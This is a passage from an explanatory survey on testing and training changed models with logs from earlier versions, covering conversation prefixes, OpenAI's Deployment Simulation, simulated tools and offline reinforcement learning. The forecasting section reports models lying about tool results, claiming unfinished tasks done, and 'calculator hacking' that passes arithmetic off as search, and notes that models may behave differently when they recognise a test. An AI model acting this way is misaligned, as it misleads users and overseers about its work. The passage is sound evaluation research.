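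| System | Recorded questions and human answers (F1) | Recorded questions, system's own answers (F1) | Live conversation (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.2 | 54.6 | 82.6% |
| GraphFlow | 64.9 | 49.6 | 81.0% |
| HAM | 65.4 | 57.2 | 87.8% |
| ExCorD | 67.7 | 61.2 | 87.9% |

F1 measures how many words an answer shares with the recorded one, so readers can compare the rankings across columns but not the scores. GraphFlow beat BERT on recorded histories but lost to it in live conversation, where ExCorD's lead over HAM also disappeared.

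The reversal between BERT and GraphFlow is less certain than it looks. Their live scores differ by 1.6 points, which is less than two standard errors even treating all the questions as independent. On questions that the passage answers, GraphFlow also scored higher in live conversation, by 83.2% to 75.9%. It scored lower overall because it was poor at recognising unanswerable ones.

The live questioners also adapted to the system. About 35% of the questions they asked BERT had no answer in the passage, compared with 21% for GraphFlow. Li and colleagues suggest that because GraphFlow seldom declined to answer, it gave people more to follow up on, even when its answers were wrong. The recorded test fixed the share of unanswerable questions at 20% for every system, though in real use it depends on the system.

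When the systems received their own answers as history, many recorded questions became invalid, including 23% of those in 100 conversations with ExCorD. In one conversation, the questioner asks for a band's first song, and the recorded answer gives a title. ExCorD replies that it cannot answer, and the next recorded question is "How did it fare?" Of the invalid questions, 44% referred to something no longer in the history, as "it" does here. Another 39% no longer fitted the conversation, and for 17% the correct answer had changed, as it did for the question about cooking the day before.

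Yet the first procedure ranked the four systems in the same order as live conversation, and the second did not, even though nearly a quarter of the first procedure's questions were invalid for ExCorD. Four systems are too few to show that the first procedure is better in general. Li and colleagues also compared pairs of systems on each passage to see which did better, and every automatic method agreed with the live judgments on fewer than 70% of the passages. They tried repairing the first procedure with software that detects questions whose references have changed and inserts the missing names. This improved agreement for most pairs of systems, but not to 70%.

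### Whose conversation a model inherits

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TurnFlow*, made a similar comparison with current language models and a simulated user who reacts to each reply. In one scenario, the owner of a small bakery with two part-time employees gradually adds early deliveries, catering, an online shop and subscription boxes to a plan, then asks for a schedule. A model passes if it recognises that the bakery can't do all this. On 200 matched cases, models passed 36.5% of the time when the simulated user reacted to their replies, 35.0% when they received recorded user messages, and 32.5% when they continued a recorded conversation by writing only the final answer.

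The averages are close, but many individual verdicts depended on which model had produced the recorded conversation. Chen and colleagues picked cases in which one model had passed and another had failed, and gave each model the other's conversation. The model that had failed now passed in 45.8% of cases when given only the recorded user messages, and in 62.5% when given the whole prefix. The model that had passed now failed in 54.2% and 60.4% of cases, respectively. When a model was given its own conversation again, the verdict changed in 3.6% of cases with only the user messages and never with the whole prefix.

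These percentages apply only to cases in which two models already disagreed, so they don't show how often verdicts would change in ordinary conversations. The control also seems too easy, because it appears to have reused the conversation that led to the original verdict. A fresh conversation between the same model and the same simulated user might also have changed some verdicts, so part of the effect could be ordinary variation between conversations. Even so, the large gap makes it hard to regard a prefix as neutral test material.

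The results also suggest why averages can be accurate even when single cases aren't. Some models continue from a success and others from a failure, and the resulting errors partly cancel. They would cancel less if the earlier model were much worse than the changed one, because most of the recorded conversations would then be going badly.

A prefix can also make a model look better than it is. *CONFETTI* (2025), a test of how models call software functions during a conversation, supplies a correct history at each turn. A model can learn from the correct calls in that history, which may inflate its scores on later turns. Similarly, in *KnowMT-Bench* (2025), models answered more factually after a clean history supplied by the researchers than after one the models had written themselves.

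The first procedure is useful for studying how a model reacts to its own earlier words. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, replayed the same user messages but replaced the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged." Because the user messages stayed fixed, any change in the final answer came from how the model responded to the altered history. They note that their results therefore leave out any effect through the user, who in a real conversation would have responded to the different replies.

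### Leaving out the earlier turns

An evaluator could try to avoid errors from prefixes by giving the changed model only the last user message. In *Beyond the Final Prompt*, Tannenbaum (2026) measured how this changes the answers, using 180 English conversations, half from a commercial collection and half from the public dataset PRISM. A model answered each final message three times, once with the full conversation, once with no earlier turns, and once with a summary of the earlier turns in at most 160 words. A second model judged whether two answers differed enough to change what the user would do, for example by recommending a different product.

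The answers with and without the earlier turns differed materially in 44.7% of cases (95% confidence interval 33.8% to 56.1%). Answers given the full conversation also scored higher for satisfying the request, at 3.80 out of 4 compared with 3.31 for those without the earlier turns. With the summary, the score rose to 3.78, but 30.8% of the answers still differed materially from those given the full conversation.

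The model wrote only one answer under each condition, so it is unclear how often two answers to the same full conversation would have differed. That rate could be substantial, because removing the earlier turns changed 31.0% of answers even where the final message looked self-contained, close to the figure for the summaries. Context may matter even for such messages, or random variation may account for a good part of both figures. The lower satisfaction scores are better evidence that removing the prefix does harm, since random variation alone would not consistently give the full conversation higher scores. Tannenbaum, who works at the firm Aiso, had no human judges check the verdicts. The rates also differed between sources, at 68.5% for the commercial conversations and 35.4% for PRISM.

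An engineer therefore can't avoid the earlier model's influence by deleting its half of the conversation, because the new model can't answer "Can I make it the day before?" without knowing which dish the user means. The second procedure keeps the prefix, even though another model helped write it.

### Forecasting misbehaviour from old conversations

OpenAI applies this procedure on a large scale in Deployment Simulation, which forecasts how often a new model will misbehave once people use it. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the method, and Williams and colleagues give more detail. The team randomly samples user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations, cuts each conversation off after the sampled message and has the unreleased model write one reply. Other language models grade that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including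 hateful content, invented facts and lies about what a tool returned. The forecast for each kind is the share of replies that show it. After the release, the same graders check real replies from the new model, and the team compares the two rates.

The 1.3 million conversations come from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, with about 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The team used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. It left out business customers, the coding product Codex and any conversation with an attached file. The forecasts therefore cover ordinary chat better than long work with documents or code.

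Real prefixes have an advantage over invented test questions because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of traditional tests as tests.

The team forecast the results for GPT-5.4 before seeing them, but analyzed the earlier releases retrospectively. It registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone inspected the production measurements. It later corrected two errors in its comparison methods.

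One baseline was Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave, which OpenAI had for nine kinds of disallowed content. Over three changes of model, the real rates of these kinds changed at least 1.5-fold in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in seven. Three of the baseline's six misses were ties, because its prompts drew no extremist content from any of the models. Across all the tracked kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation was right in 84% of the cases with changes this large.

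These percentages depend on knowing which rates changed by that much, which nobody knows before a release. With small changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 disallowed-content cases, and Challenging Prompts was right in 16.

A forecast of no change, which for GPT-5.4 means repeating GPT-5.2's rate in each category, was harder to beat. The simulation scored better than this forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It scored better in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only three of the other nine. The simulation introduced errors of its own in categories where the old rate was still about right.

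The average also depends heavily on a few common faults. For invented facts, the simulation forecast 127 cases per 100,000 replies, while the no-change forecast used GPT-5.2's rate of 268. GPT-5.4's actual rate was 322. Without this category, the simulation's average score would have been slightly better than the no-change forecast's. So the test gives no good evidence that the simulation is better overall, but it doesn't show that it is worse either.

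Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale, across 60 forecasts. But any method that gets the rough order of the faults right will have a high correlation, because some faults are more than 100 times as common as others. For the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts, the paper's printed figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the no-change forecast.

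The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. This fault first appeared with GPT-5.1. In a retrospective test, an automated search through simulated replies would have found it before that release, even though it was absent from the older model's conversations. Regenerating replies can therefore reveal a new fault even when the predicted frequency is badly wrong.

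### Splitting the error in two

A forecast can fail because the prefixes come from the wrong model or because the test environment differs from the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 reply to prefixes from its own deployment. Write r(5.4→5.2) for the rate of some fault when GPT-5.4 replies to GPT-5.2's prefixes, r(5.4→5.4) for the rate when it replies to its own, and r(5.4) for the real rate. Then

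r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

The left side is the total error. In the first bracket, the model and the test environment are the same and only the prefixes differ. In the second, the model and the prefixes' source are the same, so apart from sampling noise, the ratio can differ from 1 only if the test environment does something the real product doesn't. The two errors can partly or fully cancel. For example, if the prefixes double the forecast and the environment halves it, the forecast will be right by accident.

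For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment accounts for at least an eightfold error there (21 divided by 2.5 is about 8). Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated replies in the test and the software behind ChatGPT. They have since fixed this difference.

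Any engineer with a log can run the second comparison before trusting a replay, by having the earlier model answer its own recorded prefixes again. The model should reproduce its recorded rates. If it doesn't, the test has a fault that may look like an effect of learning when the changed model is tested.

The 2.5-fold figure concerns a single reply, so it doesn't show that the earlier model's influence on the prefixes is a modest problem over a long run. The simulation never returns that reply to a user or lets the model act on what comes back, so errors can't compound. Williams and colleagues mention preliminary experiments in which simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates, but they give no figures.

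The figure also comes from two releases in the same series that misbehaved at similar rates in many categories. Their users probably brought them similar tasks and received similar replies. Users may bring a much more capable model different requests from the first message onward, and old prefixes would not contain them. Williams and colleagues write that their results are not evidence of robustness to "step-changes in model affordances", meaning sudden additions to what a model can do.

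The first bracket also doesn't isolate the earlier model's influence, because GPT-5.2's prefixes date from December and January and GPT-5.4's from March, and people's interests changed in between. For a typical category, rates varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than they changed from one model to the next. Using the most recent conversations would probably reduce this part of the error. The bracket could also understate the earlier model's effect if the change in people's interests offset it.

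OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Replaying more conversations would lower this limit, but only for failures that can follow the prefixes in the log.

### Prefixes from much older models

Because researchers outside OpenAI can't use its private conversations, Williams and colleagues repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote a new final reply for 100,000 of them. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when using recent private conversations. They were right about which of two models would misbehave less often in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

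The WildChat conversations are too short to show that it hardly matters which model wrote the prefix, even though GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are far weaker than the models that rewrote the replies. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that about 67% of the sample had at most two user messages. In those conversations, the new model saw at most one reply from an old model, and often none. WildChat therefore mainly tests whether people's requests have changed since 2023.

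Sheahan and Carroll report that forecast errors were about 37 times larger than in the other categories for six faults related to acting with tools, such as lying about a tool's output or claiming to have finished a task. Yet they give an average error of only 3.6-fold across all eight kinds of misalignment they tracked, including these six. The two figures must use different averages, and a few very large misses probably explain the 37-fold figure. One would expect worse forecasts for these faults, because old chat conversations contain few situations in which a model uses tools.

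### Tool calls with no recorded answer

When a language model works as an agent, one reply to a user can include hundreds of tool calls, such as opening files, running programs or querying a database. Even with the prefix fixed, the changed model makes its own tool calls after the user's last message, and the log may hold no results for them. Letting the unreleased model run those calls on live systems could cause the leaks and damage that the test is supposed to predict.

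Williams and colleagues instead had another language model write the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 Codex trajectories, which are records of OpenAI employees' work with a coding agent. GPT-5.4 had produced the original trajectories, and GPT-5.5 replaced it after the prefix. GPT-5.4 also simulated the tools, and could draw on four kinds of information to do so.

The first was the original trajectory. If GPT-5.5 made the same call as the earlier model, the simulator could return the recorded result, and if the call was similar, it could adapt one. The trajectory also included temporary faults, such as a service failing to respond, which matter because unexpected failures often lead to misbehaviour. The second was a copy of the code at the time, including files not yet under version control. The simulator could run commands on this copy if they needed no network or other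 outside resources. It could also search a database of tool calls and responses from other conversations, and had read-only access to network services.

Suppose the earlier agent ran a program's tests and found one failure, while GPT-5.5 first opens a settings file. The trajectory may not include that file, but the simulator can return its true contents from the copy of the code. If GPT-5.5 looks up a bug report, a read-only service may have it. If it sends a colleague a question, no source contains the answer, so the simulator has to invent one.

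In the earlier formula, the copy of the code is a working part of W. It responds correctly to actions that nobody took at the time. Williams and colleagues note that the original trajectory is less useful when the new model takes a substantially different path, so it helps most when learning has changed the model least.

To measure realism, they showed another GPT-5.4 model a real and a simulated continuation of the same prefix and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one in 11.6% of cases without the four aids and 49.5% with all of them, where guessing would give 50%. Each aid appeared to help on its own, and combining them helped more.

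A score near 50% shows only that the simulated responses look right to this judge. A made-up file could be plausible and still lead GPT-5.5 to take a different action than the real file would have. The judge was also the same model as the simulator, and the team had adjusted the simulator's instructions over eight rounds to fool the judge, although they improved the judge's instructions too.

A second piece of evidence does not depend on appearances. When GPT-5.4 replaced itself in the simulation, its rates of misbehaviour were close to those in the real trajectories. This check, again with an unchanged model, suggests that the simulated tools did not greatly distort behaviour. But an unchanged model tends to repeat its recorded calls, for which the simulator already has the results. For GPT-5.5, the harder case, the simulation predicted more misbehaviour in most categories, but neither Williams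 and colleagues nor OpenAI reports how these forecasts compared with its behaviour after release.

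## What happens when a model keeps learning from another version's experience

In 1963, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs into a lit carousel for three hours a day over eight weeks. One kitten walked freely, and its movements pulled the other around in a carrier. Both saw much the same scenes, but only the walking kitten controlled what came into view. Held and Hein tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a surface with a shallow edge on one side and an apparent drop on the other. *Rediscovering Richard Held* reports that the kittens that had walked could tell the two sides apart, while the carried kittens showed no sign that they could.

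Held and Hein concluded that visual skills need self-generated movement to develop. *Where Is the Action in Perception?* more cautiously suggests that both kittens may have seen equally well, but the kitten that was carried had no chance to link what it saw to its own movements.

A program that learns from another version's log is in a similar position, although the log also records which actions the other version took and what rewards followed. Replaying a log as a test leaves the model unchanged, but if the model trains on the log, a mistake can persist after the replay ends.

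### One network plays and both learn

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the kitten experiment with programs that learn to play Atari video games. They gave two networks of the same design different random starting weights. The active network played the game, and software stored its most recent million steps. Both networks trained on the same samples from this store in the same order. The passive network played only to have its score measured, and it did not train on those games. The researchers call this setup tandem learning.

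Across 57 games, the passive network generally failed to learn well from data that was enough for the active network to do so. After 100 million steps, the two networks preferred different actions in more than 75% of the recorded situations, on average. Two players choosing at random among four actions would disagree about as often. Many of these disagreements are harmless, since in a game like Pong the paddle's direction often doesn't matter for a while. But if even one in ten changed what came next, half of all replays would stop matching the log within nine steps.

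### Why a wrong estimate survives

These networks estimate a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s, which is the total reward the player can expect after taking that action. The player then usually takes the action with the highest value. For each recorded step, training moves Q(s, a) toward the target

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward, s′ is the next situation and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The factor γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Because the target contains one of the network's own estimates, researchers call this bootstrapping.

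Suppose that when the email assistant gets a vague request, the true value of asking a question is 6, guessing is 5, and passing the request to a colleague is 1. The log contains questions and guesses, but the earlier model never passed a request on. The network still has to give that action a value, so it extrapolates from other cases and arrives at, say, 7. If the assistant is acting while it learns, it will pass on the next vague request, get a poor reward and lower the estimate. If it learns only from the log, nothing in the log corrects the 7, and the assistant will pass vague requests on as soon as it starts work. The error also spreads to actions that the log covers well, because any recorded step that leads to a vague request now has a target based on 7 instead of 6.

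Offline, an estimate that is too low is less dangerous than one that is too high, because it may stop the assistant from finding a good action but doesn't lead it to a bad one.

To test how much of the failure came from bootstrapping, Ostrovski and colleagues gave the passive network the active network's targets, so that both trained on identical situations, actions and targets. The passive network no longer overestimated values compared with the active one, but it still learned effectively only in the easiest games. So bootstrapping makes the errors larger but isn't needed to produce them.

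The choice of data had a stronger effect. When the active network took more random actions, the passive network's score came closer to the active one's. Randomness in the game itself, which sometimes repeated the previous action instead of the one the player chose, made no substantial difference. This fits the explanation, because only the active network's random choices add examples of actions it would otherwise avoid. More training on the same data made the passive network worse, so its lower score was not simply due to too little training.

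The way networks extrapolate also mattered. The passive network played as well as the active one when it used the active network's layers for everything except the final step. It also did much better when it copied the active network's value estimates for all actions, including those the active network didn't take. An ordinary log doesn't contain those estimates, and even with them the passive network still played worse in some games.

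### Starting from an exact copy

To rule out the two networks' different starting weights as the cause of the failure, Ostrovski and colleagues trained a network for part of the usual time and then copied it. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy trained on the data from that play. The email assistant's overnight training works in much the same way.

The copy started as a strong player and trained on data from its own starting policy, but its play soon collapsed in all but the easiest games. The data stopped being on-policy once training changed the copy. If a slightly wrong estimate then leads the copy to prefer an action that the original rarely took, the data contains few examples that could correct the estimate.

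The copy's play also collapsed when it was trained by ordinary supervised learning. It learned to predict the total reward that had followed each recorded action, so its targets contained none of its own estimates. Its play collapsed even though its predictions on the recorded data became accurate. To choose an action, a player has to compare the usual action with its alternatives, and a network can predict the usual action's reward very well while being wrong about the others. Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that the data should overlap with the behaviour of the policy that training will produce, but that policy does not exist when training starts.

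In a variant of the original experiment, both networks played, and the passive one trained on a mixture of their data. The gap between them shrank substantially when 10 to 20% of that mixture was the passive network's own data, and disappeared when the mixture was even. The experiment covered only a few games, and a full study was left for later work, so the percentages are a rough guide. Mixing fresh experience into offline training is also common practice.

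### When the log is large and varied

Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019), in *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, had reported much better results on the same kind of games. They recorded all the experience of DQN, a game-playing network, as it learned 60 Atari games. Each log contained about 50 million steps, from the first random moves to expert play. They trained new networks on these logs alone, for five times as many updates as the original had received. In the table, 0% is the score of random play and 100% is the score of the fully trained DQN.

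| Network trained only on the log | Median score | Games in which it beat the original (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, as originally designed | 83.4% | 17 |
| DQN with the Adam optimiser | 111.9% | 41 |
| QR-DQN | 118.9% | 45 |
| REM | 123.8% | 49 |

An optimiser is the procedure that uses errors to update the weights, and Adam is newer than the optimiser in the original DQN. QR-DQN estimates the whole range of rewards that might follow an action, instead of only the average. REM, Agarwal and colleagues' method, trains many estimates together in random mixtures.

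Only the first row compares a learner with itself, and there the offline version usually did worse. The other rows compare a better learner offline with a weaker one online, so they don't show that learning from a log is as good as playing. When Ostrovski and colleagues used Adam for both of their networks, both improved, but the gap between them stayed about the same. Still, the offline networks in the lower rows typically played better than the best policy in their log, even though they never acted during training.

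Ostrovski and colleagues attribute the different results mainly to the amount of data, since their networks learned from only the latest million steps. They tested this by giving the passive network larger stores, though still smaller than the logs Agarwal and colleagues used. Its performance took longer to fall but eventually dropped well below the active network's. This is consistent with their explanation but doesn't confirm it for logs as large as Agarwal and colleagues'.

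The variety of the recorded data may matter more than the amount. A copied network collapsed faster when it trained on an unlimited stream of data from one unchanging policy than when it trained on a fixed store of a million steps from many successive versions. Agarwal and colleagues' logs contain every stage of learning, including many bad moves and what they led to. An assistant whose weights stay fixed during the day produces a log from one unchanging policy, which is the less useful kind.

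### The same problem with a learned model of the world

In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025), Chen, Shi and colleagues tested whether agents benefit from learning how the world works before learning how to act. Their agents used DreamerV3, a method that trains a network to predict what follows each action, then trains the policy on sequences the network generates. The network's estimate of W should be reusable because the agent's learning doesn't change W.

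On 31 tasks, mostly simulated robots, the agents that learned offline generally did worse than the active agent, which had collected the data. Their predictions were reliable only near the recorded actions, and the policy learned to exploit errors elsewhere. In a simple maze, the places on the active agent's final route appeared a median of 650 times in its training data. The medians for two offline agents were 54.5 and 37, and neither reached the goal. Training only on the later, more expert half of a log gave worse results, because an expert rarely visits the places where a learner goes wrong.

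Data from an agent that sought out unfamiliar situations improved offline learning, and agents trained on this data often did at least as well as the agent that collected it. But on two difficult tasks, agents trained on data from pure exploration scored much lower than agents trained on data from an agent that pursued the task, because much of the exploration was irrelevant. Rewarding an agent for both exploring and pursuing the task gave better data for at least one of these tasks.

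Chen and colleagues also let offline agents collect some data of their own. Adding about 10% was enough to match the active agent on the tasks they highlight. When an agent collected data only if its predictions were much worse on its own test runs than on the log, an average of 5.67% gave similar results. These figures exclude the test runs, so the agents needed more contact with the environment than that. The results agree well with those for Atari, given how different the learning methods are, but all the tasks were games or simulations, where collecting data is easy.

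### Replaying a language model's training run

A language model trained by reinforcement learning generates its own training data. In November 2026, Sheng, Gu and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, asked whether they could store this data and use it to repeat the training later. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on maths problems for 1,000 steps. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 256 problems, software marked each answer right or wrong, and a training algorithm called MaxRL adjusted the weights. They then restarted from the original model and repeated the updates with the stored answers, in the same order and with the same rewards and settings.

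If the calculations were exactly repeatable, the second run would be identical to the first, but large networks give slightly different results depending on the order in which a computer adds numbers. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an extreme example from very coarse 4-bit arithmetic, in which (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 is 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) is 2. The model in the second run therefore soon differed slightly from the one that had written the answers. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, rose at first but fell to nearly zero by step 100. A form of importance weighting delayed the failure until about step 600, when accuracy dropped sharply and only partly recovered.

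The failure came from the learning rule. The inputs were valid, because the maths problems came from a fixed collection and, as with the image classifier, the model's answers had no effect on which one came next. The rewards were valid too, since a correct answer is correct whichever model writes it.

### What the baseline does off-policy

Take one maths problem, and let π be the model that wrote the stored answers and π̂ the replayed model. The reward r(y) is 1 if answer y is right and 0 if it is wrong. The learning rule compares each reward with a baseline p, which is π's average reward on this problem. The average update is

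g = E[(r(y) − p) · ∇log π̂(y)], with y drawn from π

Here E is the average over answers, and ∇log π̂(y), known as the score, is the change in the weights that most increases the log probability of y. The rule makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. (MaxRL also divides the update by p, which changes its size for each problem but not its direction.)

On-policy, π̂ is the same as π, and the average score is

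∑ π̂(y) · ∇log π̂(y) = ∑ ∇π̂(y) = ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities of all answers always add up to 1. Subtracting p from every reward therefore doesn't change the average update. It only makes the updates less noisy, which is why training algorithms include it.

Off-policy, the average is over answers from π, and it need not be zero. To see what it does, one can use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π‖π̂) = ∑ π(y) · log(π(y)/π̂(y)), which is zero if the two models agree and grows as π̂ gives less probability to the answers that π writes. Only the part with log π̂ depends on the replayed model's weights, so

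∑ π(y) · ∇log π̂(y) = −∇KL(π‖π̂)

The baseline multiplies this by −p, so it contributes +p · ∇KL(π‖π̂) to the update. Since training moves the weights in the direction of g, this term *increases* the divergence and pushes the replayed model away from the model that produced the data. The same calculation for the rewards, with π⁺ as π's distribution over right answers only, gives the full update:

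g = p · ∇[KL(π‖π̂) − KL(π⁺‖π̂)]

So training pulls π̂ toward the earlier model's right answers but pushes it away from the earlier model's answers as a whole.

Suppose the earlier model gave the right answer half the time and one particular wrong answer the other half. The model now learning from its record has drifted slightly and gives each of these 49% of the time, with nonsense making up the other 2%. A network computes a raw number for each answer, then converts these numbers into probabilities. Reinforcing the right answers lowers the raw number for nonsense by 0.01 per unit of step size, but the baseline raises it by the same amount. Replay therefore doesn't correct the error, because the learner's own mistake is missing from the data, as in the Atari experiments. If the model trained on its own answers instead, about 2% of them would be nonsense and get no reward, and training would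 lower the raw number for nonsense by about 0.01 per unit of step size.

In a long answer, replay can also make such errors grow. Marek and Ryabinin analyse each token (roughly a word) given the text before it. Once a stored answer contains a mistake, it will probably score below the average for the problem, so the rule tends to lower the probability of whatever the earlier model wrote next. Probabilities must add up to 1, so continuations that the earlier model would not have written become more likely, including nonsense. After a promising beginning, the rule instead moves the replayed model toward the earlier one. The baseline balances these effects over whole answers but not at each point within them.

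Marek and Ryabinin also found that the sign of the weights matters offline. When they trained a model of the same size on stored answers to a number puzzle, training was stable only if no answer had a negative weight. A baseline gives every wrong answer a negative weight. Marek and Ryabinin cite Ren and Sutherland's explanation that training can keep lowering a bad answer's log probability because log probability has no lower limit. When the model writes its own answers, it soon stops producing a bad one, so training stops lowering that answer's probability. A stored answer stays in the data, so training can keep lowering its probability even after the model has become very unlikely to produce it.

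To correct this, Marek and Ryabinin subtract the average score at each point in the answer, which removes the baseline's average effect even off-policy. In a second replay by Sheng and colleagues, with a smaller model and primary-school maths problems, this reduced the drift, but the model still fell behind the original run, even when they added importance weighting. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) adds a penalty for moving away from the model that produced the data.

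Not every replay with a baseline collapses. When Sheng and colleagues used the same training algorithm for an image classifier that earned rewards for guessing labels, the replay's accuracy stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the original. This may be because a label is a single choice, so small errors can't build up as they can over a long answer.

### Copying every answer, right or wrong

Sheng and colleagues had more success when they ignored the rewards. In maximum-likelihood replay, the model simply learns to make all the stored answers more likely. It takes one update on each batch, in the original order. The average loss for a problem is

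−∑ π(y) · log π̂(y) = KL(π‖π̂) + a constant

Training therefore reduces the divergence that the baseline increases. In the example with 2% nonsense, it lowers the raw number for nonsense by 0.02 and raises the other two by 0.01 each. If the replayed model drifts, training on the next batch moves it back.

A model can improve even while copying wrong answers. The untrained model wrote the first batch, so copying that batch teaches it nothing new on average. The first update of the original run made right answers slightly more common in the second batch, and each later batch reflects all the updates before it. A model that copies the batches in order follows this change about one step behind. The rewards matter only because they shaped the original run.

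Sheng and colleagues compared the replayed model with the original on four tests throughout the run. They measured how often at least one of k answers was right, for several values of k, and averaged the differences. The last column shows the average difference for an untrained model.

| Test | Gap after maximum-likelihood replay (percentage points) | Gap with no training (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
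| MATH-500 | 0.2 | 5.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 0.6 | 49.0 |
| AIME25 (competition maths) | 1.1 | 2.5 |

The logic puzzles, for which the model was trained separately, are the strongest evidence because the model started with almost no right answers and improved a great deal. The AIME25 result is weaker than the small gap suggests, because the original model improved so little on this test that an untrained model would have been only 2.5 points away from it on average.

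Each batch pulls the model toward the version that produced it, so the order of the batches makes a large difference. When the model trained on the same batches in reverse order, seeing each once, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 57% to 70% over the first 100 updates, because it was copying the best version's answers. Accuracy then fell back to about 57% as the batches got older. In random order, accuracy levelled off below the original run's.

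A model can skip most of the recorded history. On three of the tests, training the untrained model repeatedly on only the last batch of 4,096 answers brought it within one percentage point of the original's final performance. The smaller model needed the last 50 batches to get that close on its maths problems.

If the email assistant were trained to copy Tuesday's log by maximum likelihood after it had learned to ask questions, the training would pull it back toward sending a guess 95% of the time. Such training is useful for preserving old skills but harmful when the developers wanted to remove the old habit.

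The mathematics tasks were also easier to copy than a day of email, because nothing outside the model responds while it is writing an answer. Copying logged emails is imitation learning, so the compounding errors that Ross and Bagnell described could still occur once the copy starts handling email itself.

### Repeating the learning but not the experience

Some learning can be repeated exactly. In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) trained a simulated car that stores its value estimates in a table, with one number for each combination of situation and action. Updating one entry doesn't change the others. They logged every step, its reward and the size of each update. When they repeated all the updates from the same initial table, they got an identical final table.

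They used this to find out how bad experiences, such as leaving the road or touching the edge of the lane, had affected the car's decisions. The main task was a 232-metre loop with four junctions, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. The log of the last 1,200 training episodes contained 344,627 updates, of which 75,614 were bad experiences. With all the updates, the car reached the goal from 33 of 40 test positions. It never reached the goal when they left out the bad experiences, or when they kept them but removed the penalties.

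They traced one of the trained car's decisions, to brake and steer left instead of accelerating straight ahead, to a single event in training. In episode 435, the car had accelerated straight ahead in the same situation and run off the road, which lowered that action's estimated value from 41.65 to 32.53. When they repeated the training without that update, the car preferred to go straight.

This shows how the car's table depends on a fixed log, but not how the car would have developed if the event had never happened or had carried no penalty. Without the penalty, the car might have gone straight at that point again in later episodes, left the road more often and reached situations that the log doesn't contain. A rule-based teacher sometimes took over during training, and it might have done so at different moments. Irfan and colleagues state this limit. Their method recalculates how each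 recorded step would have changed the policy but keeps all the later steps as they were.

The result of 0 out of 40 is therefore not a prediction for a car trained without penalties. It also comes from a single training run, and the edits affected 22% of the updates. Irfan and colleagues didn't remove an equal number of ordinary updates for comparison, so part of the effect may come from how many updates they changed. In three of the six stages of training, the same edits made almost no difference. To find out how a car trained without the penalties would drive, they would have to train a new one in the simulator and let it collect its own log.

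## Old memories and old words read by a changed model

The simulated car looked up its current situation in a table, so within an episode it carried nothing from one step to the next. Many models carry information forward, such as a running summary, stored calculations, or notes and messages they wrote earlier. If a log includes these, the changed model reads what the earlier model produced, which can mislead it even when every input from outside is still correct.

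### A summary computed with old weights

A recurrent network processes its inputs one at a time and keeps a recurrent state, a list of numbers that summarises what it has processed so far. It uses its weights to calculate each new state from the previous state and the next input. Training changes the weights, so it can also change what the numbers represent. Suppose that on Tuesday, a recurrent version of the email assistant uses a high twelfth number to represent that the user prefers afternoon meetings. After training that night, a high twelfth number may represent urgency instead. If an engineer restores Tuesday's state on Wednesday, the numbers will be accurate, but the changed model may treat the user's preference for afternoon meetings as a sign of urgency.

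Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem in programs that learn games from replay. Their stored sequences usually began in the middle of a game, so the network needed a starting state. Starting from a zero state loses everything that happened earlier and can teach the network not to rely on its memory. Storing the player's state with the sequence preserves that history, but only as the old weights encoded it.

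They also tried a "burn-in", in which the current network runs through the first 20 or 40 steps of a sequence without learning from them. It then learns from the next 80 steps, starting from the state it has reached.

To measure the mismatch, they gave the current network two states for the same moment and compared the resulting Q-values. One was the state m̂ that the network had reached during replay, and the other was the state m in the log:

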